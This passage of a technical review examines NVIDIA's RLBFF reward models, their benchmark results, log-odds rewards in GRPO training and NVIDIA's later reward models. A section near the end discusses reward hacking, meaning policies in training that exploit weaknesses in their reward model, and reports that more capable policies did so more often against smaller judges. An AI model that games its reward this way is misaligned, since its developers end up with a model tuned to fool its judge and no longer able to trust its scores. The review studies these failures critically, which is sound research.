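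RewardAnything, for example, scores 77.1 when the better response comes first, 65.1 when it comes second, and 62.6 when the model must choose correctly in both orders. These figures imply that it chose whichever response came first on 14.5% of pairs, and whichever came second on 2.5%. Its average over the two orders is 71.1, so requiring a correct choice in both orders accounts for about 8 of the 19 points between RewardAnything and the generative RLBFF model. RewardAnything is also smaller, with 8 billion parameters to the RLBFF model's 32 billion.

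The rule is fair, since a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the responses is less useful. But users can run a pairwise judge in both orders and average the results, which takes twice the compute.

It is also unclear how much RLBFF training contributed to the generative model's scores, because the team reports no scores for Qwen3-32B before training. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) lists several judges built on the same model that score 80.8 to 88.1 on RM-Bench and 70.9 to 80.9 on JudgeBench. Those judges may have used different prompts and scoring rules, but their results suggest Qwen3-32B was already a strong judge.

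### Does PrincipleBench test whether a model follows principles?

PrincipleBench is meant to measure how well a reward model follows a named principle, but the Bradley-Terry model scores 89.5 without being given the principle. On the accuracy items, it beats the scalar model, 91.5 to 89.4.

This is probably because a response with a clear fault is usually worse overall. If one answer repeats itself and the other doesn't, a model that only scores overall quality will tend to pick the right one. Requiring all three annotators to agree probably strengthens this tendency, because they are more likely to agree on obvious faults.

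A better test would include pairs where the principles conflict, such as an accurate but rambling response and a concise but wrong one. A model that follows principles should prefer the first for "accuracy" and the second for "conciseness", while a Bradley-Terry model would have to rank them the same way both times. PrincipleBench wasn't designed around such reversals, so a high score on it is weak evidence that users can steer the model. The drop on JudgeBench with a fixed principle is better evidence that the wording affects the scores, though it doesn't show that the model interprets each principle as a person would.

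### When does written reasoning help?

On PrincipleBench the generative model scores 83.8, below every scalar model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because generative reward models usually start from reasoning models, which developers train on maths, code and logic problems with right and wrong answers. Such a model may judge responses mainly on correctness and give too little weight to qualities such as clarity or lack of repetition.

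The generative model may put too much weight on correctness, which would explain some of the results. It scores 82.1 on repetition, where the scalar model gets every item right. But it also trails on accuracy, with 84.0 against 89.4, where an emphasis on correctness should help. Its weakest domain is science and maths, at 70.8. Something else is probably involved, and the team didn't test the explanation directly.

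The two Flexible Principles models also started from different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing Qwen3 models as judges with the reasoning mode on or off. It used models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes made judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

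The RLBFF scores follow a similar pattern. The generative model scores ten points higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench maths and eleven points higher on JudgeBench reasoning, but less than one point higher on JudgeBench knowledge and five points lower on RM-Bench chat. Reasoning can help outside maths and code when a task requires careful argument. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that it usually improved judgments of legal answers.

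For judges that don't reason in writing, how the verdict is read also matters. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked small Qwen3 models whether responses met particular criteria and compared the verdicts with GPT-4o's. They got the verdicts in three ways: reading the model's written answer, taking the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" (as RLBFF does), and training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations.

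On one of their datasets, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a weighted accuracy of 0.518 with written verdicts, 0.766 with log-probabilities and 0.875 with the probe. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.888, 0.907 and 0.914. This supports RLBFF's use of log-probabilities, particularly for small models, and suggests that a probe might be more accurate still. The differences between methods may be smaller for RLBFF's scalar model, which was trained to answer "Yes" or "No". None of the three methods included written reasoning, so the study doesn't compare it with one-token scores.

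### Later scores

Newer models have overtaken the RLBFF reward models on both public benchmarks. In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, a larger generative reward model that compares two responses. It scores 87.3 on RM-Bench and 87.4 on JudgeBench, where it judges 21 more pairs correctly than the generative RLBFF model. But on hard RM-Bench items it scores 77.4, compared with 83.4 for the generative RLBFF model and 80.5 for the scalar one. It also has a wider gap between easy and hard items, so the RLBFF models still appear to be less swayed by style.

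A judge based on Qwen3-235B has the highest RM-Bench score in the *Auto-Rubric* comparison, at 90.5. But papers don't always compare the same models. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes an RM-Bench score of 79.2 as state of the art, though the generative RLBFF model had scored seven points higher the year before.

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a 550-billion-parameter generative reward model that accepts principles from the user, as the RLBFF models do. Its model card gives no scores for RM-Bench or JudgeBench.

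## Does training a language model on these rewards improve it?

A reward model can rank existing responses well but work poorly for training, because the model being trained keeps writing new responses and moves towards whatever scores highly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-32B with their generative reward model. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with their Bradley-Terry model instead raised it only to 47.5. Binary flexible feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the two reward models also differ in size and in whether they write out their reasoning.

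### The training run

The policy trained on the same 33,000 examples as the reward model. Each example contains a prompt, a principle and an old response with its yes/no label, but policy training needs only the prompt and the principle. It works as follows:

1. The policy reads the prompt and writes four responses, without seeing the principle.
2. The generative reward model judges each response against the principle and returns the log-odds of "Yes".
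3. GRPO compares the four scores and makes the above-average responses more likely.

The reward model gives a higher reward when a response satisfies the principle, whether the original label was yes or no. For example, if annotators agreed that an old coding answer lacked inline comments, the policy now gets a higher reward for including them.

The policy isn't shown which principle will apply, so it does best by satisfying the qualities that people usually mention for that kind of request. Only the examples whose principle concerns accuracy or correctness discourage false answers.

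The run took 864 node-hours, or 6,912 chip-hours, on top of the 4,096 for the reward model. Wang and colleagues planned three passes through the data but kept the policy from step 170. If a step means one batch of 128 prompts, that policy had been trained on about 22,000 examples, less than one full pass. They don't explain how they chose that step.

### Why the reward is not simply 0 or 1

Log-odds rewards almost always differ a little between responses, so the policy can learn from nearly every prompt. If each response instead earned 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the policy would learn nothing from a group of four passes, because no response would score above average.

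Suppose the reward model gives four responses the "Yes" probabilities below. The lower rows show each response's advantage, which is its reward after GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 | 3.48 | 4.60 |
| Advantage with a 0/1 reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
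| Advantage with the probability as reward | -1.57 | -0.07 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| Advantage with log-odds as reward | -1.27 | -0.41 | 0.20 | 1.48 |

Using the plain probability $p$ would also solve the problem of identical rewards. Log-odds give extra weight to changes in $p$ when success or failure is nearly certain, because the slope of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. The slope is 4 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 101 when $p$ is 0.99.

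Wang and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation of 10,000 groups, each with 16 made-up probabilities. They calculated each response's weight, meaning how strongly it would influence the update relative to the average for its group. Responses with a probability above 0.99 had a weight of 3.34 with log-odds, 1.86 with the plain probability and 1.01 with a 0/1 reward. Those with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 had a weight of 0.73 with log-odds.

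These weights don't carry over directly to the real run, which used groups of four. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so a single response can account for at most half of the total absolute deviation. In a group of four, that limits its weight to twice the average. A weight of 3.34 is therefore impossible, though log-odds still give more weight to the extremes.

The shape of the curve also changes how many responses GRPO reinforces. When all the responses are good, the best one raises the mean so that most of the others fall below the mean, and the policy concentrates on the few best. When all are bad, the worst one lowers the mean, and GRPO reinforces most of the others, encouraging the policy to try alternatives. Wang and colleagues think this may help training. They didn't train a policy with a 0/1 reward or the plain probability, so there is no direct evidence that log-odds produce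 a better model.

Getting a signal from every prompt also has a drawback, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny spread of scores as influential as a large one. The generative model's score depends on the particular reasoning it generates, so when four responses are about equally good, some of the training signal comes from random variation in the scores.

Wang and colleagues point out that log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so the best possible response is the same under either reward. This holds for a single principle, but not necessarily for an average over several. Suppose one response has a 0.99 probability of being clear and 0.30 of being accurate, while another has 0.80 for both. The second has the higher average probability (0.80 against 0.645), but the first has the higher average log-odds (1.87 against 1.39). GRPO's rescaling changes the exact trade-off,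 but a reward that gives extra weight to extreme probabilities can still favour a response that is excellent in one respect and poor in another.

### The benchmark results

The team used three benchmarks, each with an AI model as the judge:

- **MT-Bench** has 80 two-turn tasks in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. GPT-4 Turbo scores the answers out of 10, with human-checked reference answers for maths, coding and reasoning.
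- **Arena Hard v2** has 500 difficult requests from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models. Most involve coding or maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini, which therefore scores 50 by definition.
- **WildBench** has 1,024 varied requests from real users, and GPT-4o scores the answers.

| | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
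| Qwen3-32B | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.57 |
| Qwen3-32B with Bradley-Terry training | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.38 |
| Qwen3-32B with RLBFF training | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.33 |
| o3-mini | 9.26 | 50.0 | 71.64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.49 | 57.4 | 64.24 |

The clearest evidence is from Arena Hard v2, where the RLBFF policy's 95% confidence interval is 54.0 to 57.0, well above the Bradley-Terry policy's 46.1 to 49.2. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, and the team reports one run for each policy.

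On WildBench, the RLBFF policy improved in all five categories, with gains ranging from 1.4 points in coding to 4.7 in data analysis. Bradley-Terry training left the overall score almost unchanged. The MT-Bench differences are too small to mean much, since Qwen3-32B was already close to the maximum.

Wang and colleagues describe the policy as matching or exceeding o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. The results are mixed, but the description is fair, since the policy beats o3-mini on two of three benchmarks and its Arena Hard score is close to R1's. However, Qwen3-32B already beat o3-mini on MT-Bench and R1 on WildBench before the extra training. Both o3-mini and R1 date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that the policy is near the best models of late 2026.

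The R1 score on Arena Hard is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues report 57.4 in their results table but 48.0 in their appendix, although both scores use the same judge and no style control. A different version of R1 or newly generated answers could explain the gap, but they don't mention it. The comparison among the three Qwen policies doesn't depend on R1's score.

### Is binary feedback responsible for the gain?

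Replacing the 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model with the 32-billion-parameter generative one changes both the labels and the type of judge. The generative model's written reasoning could account for much of the 8.1-point difference on Arena Hard, because most of the prompts involve coding or maths, where reasoning helps judges most.

The two policies may also differ in tuning. Wang and colleagues list the best learning rate and stopping point for the RLBFF policy but not for the Bradley-Terry one, so it is unclear whether they put the same effort into tuning both.

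A second experiment used the scalar Flexible Principles model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the reward model's own starting model.

| | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8.29 | 5.7 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLBFF training | 9.17 | 11.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 12.2 | 59.3 |

RLBFF training can improve a policy without a reasoning judge. Llama's gains on MT-Bench and WildBench are larger than Qwen3-32B's, although Llama had more room to improve. Wang and colleagues attribute Llama's lower final scores partly to the scalar reward model's lack of reasoning. But the policies started so far apart (5.7 for Llama and 44.0 for Qwen3-32B on Arena Hard) that their final scores are weak evidence about the reward models.

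The second experiment has no Bradley-Terry run, which would have been the cleaner test. Both scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learned from the same prompts and responses, so the main remaining difference would have been the feedback. The team could also have trained Qwen3-32B with a reasoning judge that had learned from preferences. NVIDIA already had one with 49 billion parameters, and the team included it in their reward-model benchmarks.

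### Length, formatting and the AI judges

AI judges often prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Arena Hard offers style control, a statistical adjustment for these features, but Wang and colleagues didn't use it because they found that the adjustment depends on which other models' judgments are stored on the user's computer. With style control, DeepSeek R1 scored 58.0 on the official leaderboard but 50.1 when they ran the same script on existing answers. Scores without style control were the same in every setup they tried.

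That is a good reason not to compare style-controlled scores from different computers, but a weaker reason to leave them out altogether. The team could have scored all three Qwen policies on one computer with the same adjustment, or reported the average answer length. Without either, readers can't tell whether some of the 11.6-point gain comes from longer or more elaborate answers.

The choice of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the Arena Hard judge is easier to defend. Arena Hard also allows GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 ranked seven OpenAI models at the top and placed Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1-mini. Human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 1st and GPT-4.1-mini 34th. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated two OpenAI models above itself. None of the three benchmark judges comes from the Qwen family, so a judge's bias toward its own family's writing can't explain the policy's gains.

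Response length also affects the claim about cost, because models are priced per token. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-RLBFF* (2025) reports that the released policy performs similarly to R1 and o3-mini at less than 5% of their inference cost. The figure is based on September 2025 prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. For Qwen3-32B, a million tokens then cost 1.8 cents to read and 7.2 cents to write, about a twenty-fifth of R1's price. RLBFF improves the model's answers without changing its size or architecture, so the trained policy costs the same per token as the original Qwen3-32B and the Bradley-Terry policy.

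The calculation also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, but training can change that number. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on a later language model, describes responses growing rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't read. The developers added a bonus for responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, which cut length by 30% without reducing accuracy. The RLBFF team doesn't describe any control on response length.

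### Did RLBFF reduce reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking during policy training. Their reward models resisted misleading style on RM-Bench, but that benchmark uses fixed responses, and a policy in training can exploit weaknesses that a fixed set doesn't reveal.

The team could have measured reward hacking by comparing the policy's reward with human ratings throughout training. If the reward rose while the ratings stayed flat or fell, that would suggest hacking. They could also have checked whether answers rewarded for clarity became less accurate. The benchmark gains make a severe collapse unlikely, at least at step 170, but they can't rule out milder hacking that also raises scores from AI judges. The penalty for drifting from the starting model and the early stopping point may have limited hacking.

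The team also reports no exact-answer tests of the trained policy, such as maths problems with a known solution. Such tests would have shown, without relying on a judge's preferences, whether training for general response quality weakened other skills.

While training Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in 2026, NVIDIA found that more capable policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. Reasoning judges (generative reward models) reduced this exploitation, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger judge from Ultra itself. A 32-billion-parameter judge that works for a policy of the same size may therefore be too weak for a much stronger one.

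### What NVIDIA did next

For Nemotron 3 Nano, its first major model after the RLBFF paper, NVIDIA used a pairwise judge instead of principles. The judge, Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, had overtaken the RLBFF reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a six-point scale. Nano generated 16 responses per prompt, so comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments. The developers instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one with the next, so that each appeared once first and once second. This took 16 judgments, as many as RLBFF would need to score the responses separately.

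Nemotron-Cascade 2, another NVIDIA model, was trained with the same kind of judge, but the judge compared every pair. In one test during development, RLHF raised the Arena Hard v2 score from 71.5 to 80.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 on creative writing. The sizes of these gains can't be compared with those in the RLBFF experiment because the starting model and set-up differ. But they do show that a reasoning judge can produce large improvements on this benchmark without stated principles, so the comparison missing from the RLBFF paper is more important.

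Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from 2026, was again trained using principles. Its developers cited RLBFF as the precedent and trained a principle-following reward model to guide behaviour in particular areas, such as safety and how the model describes its own identity. They used the reward model throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and in a final RLHF stage.

The reward model for Nemotron 3 Ultra also accepts principles, and judges general helpfulness if it receives none. It compares two responses on each principle, then gives an overall score that serves as the reward. After each round of training, the developers looked for weaknesses in the policy and could target them without retraining the reward model. SALMON's developers found much the same advantage when they wrote new principles against particular kinds of reward hacking.

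In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the reward model now compares every response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is its average score on several criteria. The developers used this reward model to train a specialist chat model, then transferred that model's abilities to Nemotron 3.5 Super. For their in-house chat benchmark, they judged each pair of responses in both orders and adjusted for length. The same precautions would have made the Arena Hard results for RLBFF more reliable.

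NVIDIA has kept the idea of a reward model that follows chosen principles, but its later reward models compare responses instead of judging each one separately as yes or no. None of the reports isolates the effect of the principles on the final model, so we can tell from their adoption that NVIDIA's developers found them useful, but we can't tell how much they contributed.

### Objections and alternatives

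*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that a generative reward model can guess a yes/no label correctly without sound reasoning, so training may reward bad reasoning. This applies to RLBFF's generative model, because its training checks only the verdict. Before the consensus filter, always answering "Yes" would have been right for about 65% of the labels. The log-odds reward helps a little, since a hesitant guess gets a lower reward than a confident correct answer, but a model can also be confident for bad reasons. RLBFF could have checked the reasoning against the annotators' comments, but it doesn't. The objection doesn't affect the scalar model, which writes no reasoning.

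Poor criteria can also mislead a judge. *C2* (2026) addresses this by training the judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading before it chooses between two responses. The judge gains or loses one point each for following the required format, assessing the rubric correctly and choosing the preferred response. RLBFF has no equivalent step, so its reward models apply whatever principle they receive. The risk is smaller during policy training, where each principle comes from comments on responses to the same prompt. Users who write their own principles face more risk, given how much small changes in wording affected the JudgeBench scores.

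*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, combines all the criteria in a prompt's rubric into one reward. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name the likely cause, mention a warning sign and avoid a dangerous recommendation. An answer that met only one of these criteria would get a lower reward than one that met all three, whereas an RLBFF example would reward the quality named in its principle. But a person or model has to write a suitable rubric for every prompt, while RLBFF can reuse a principle such as "accuracy" across thousands of prompts.

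In relative terms, the best version of Gunjal and colleagues' method improved on judges that give a single rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so that gain doesn't depend on an AI judge's preferences. They also found that rubrics made results more consistent between judges of different sizes and helped smaller judges in particular. Their baselines and tasks differ from those for RLBFF, so the results don't establish which method trains the better policy.
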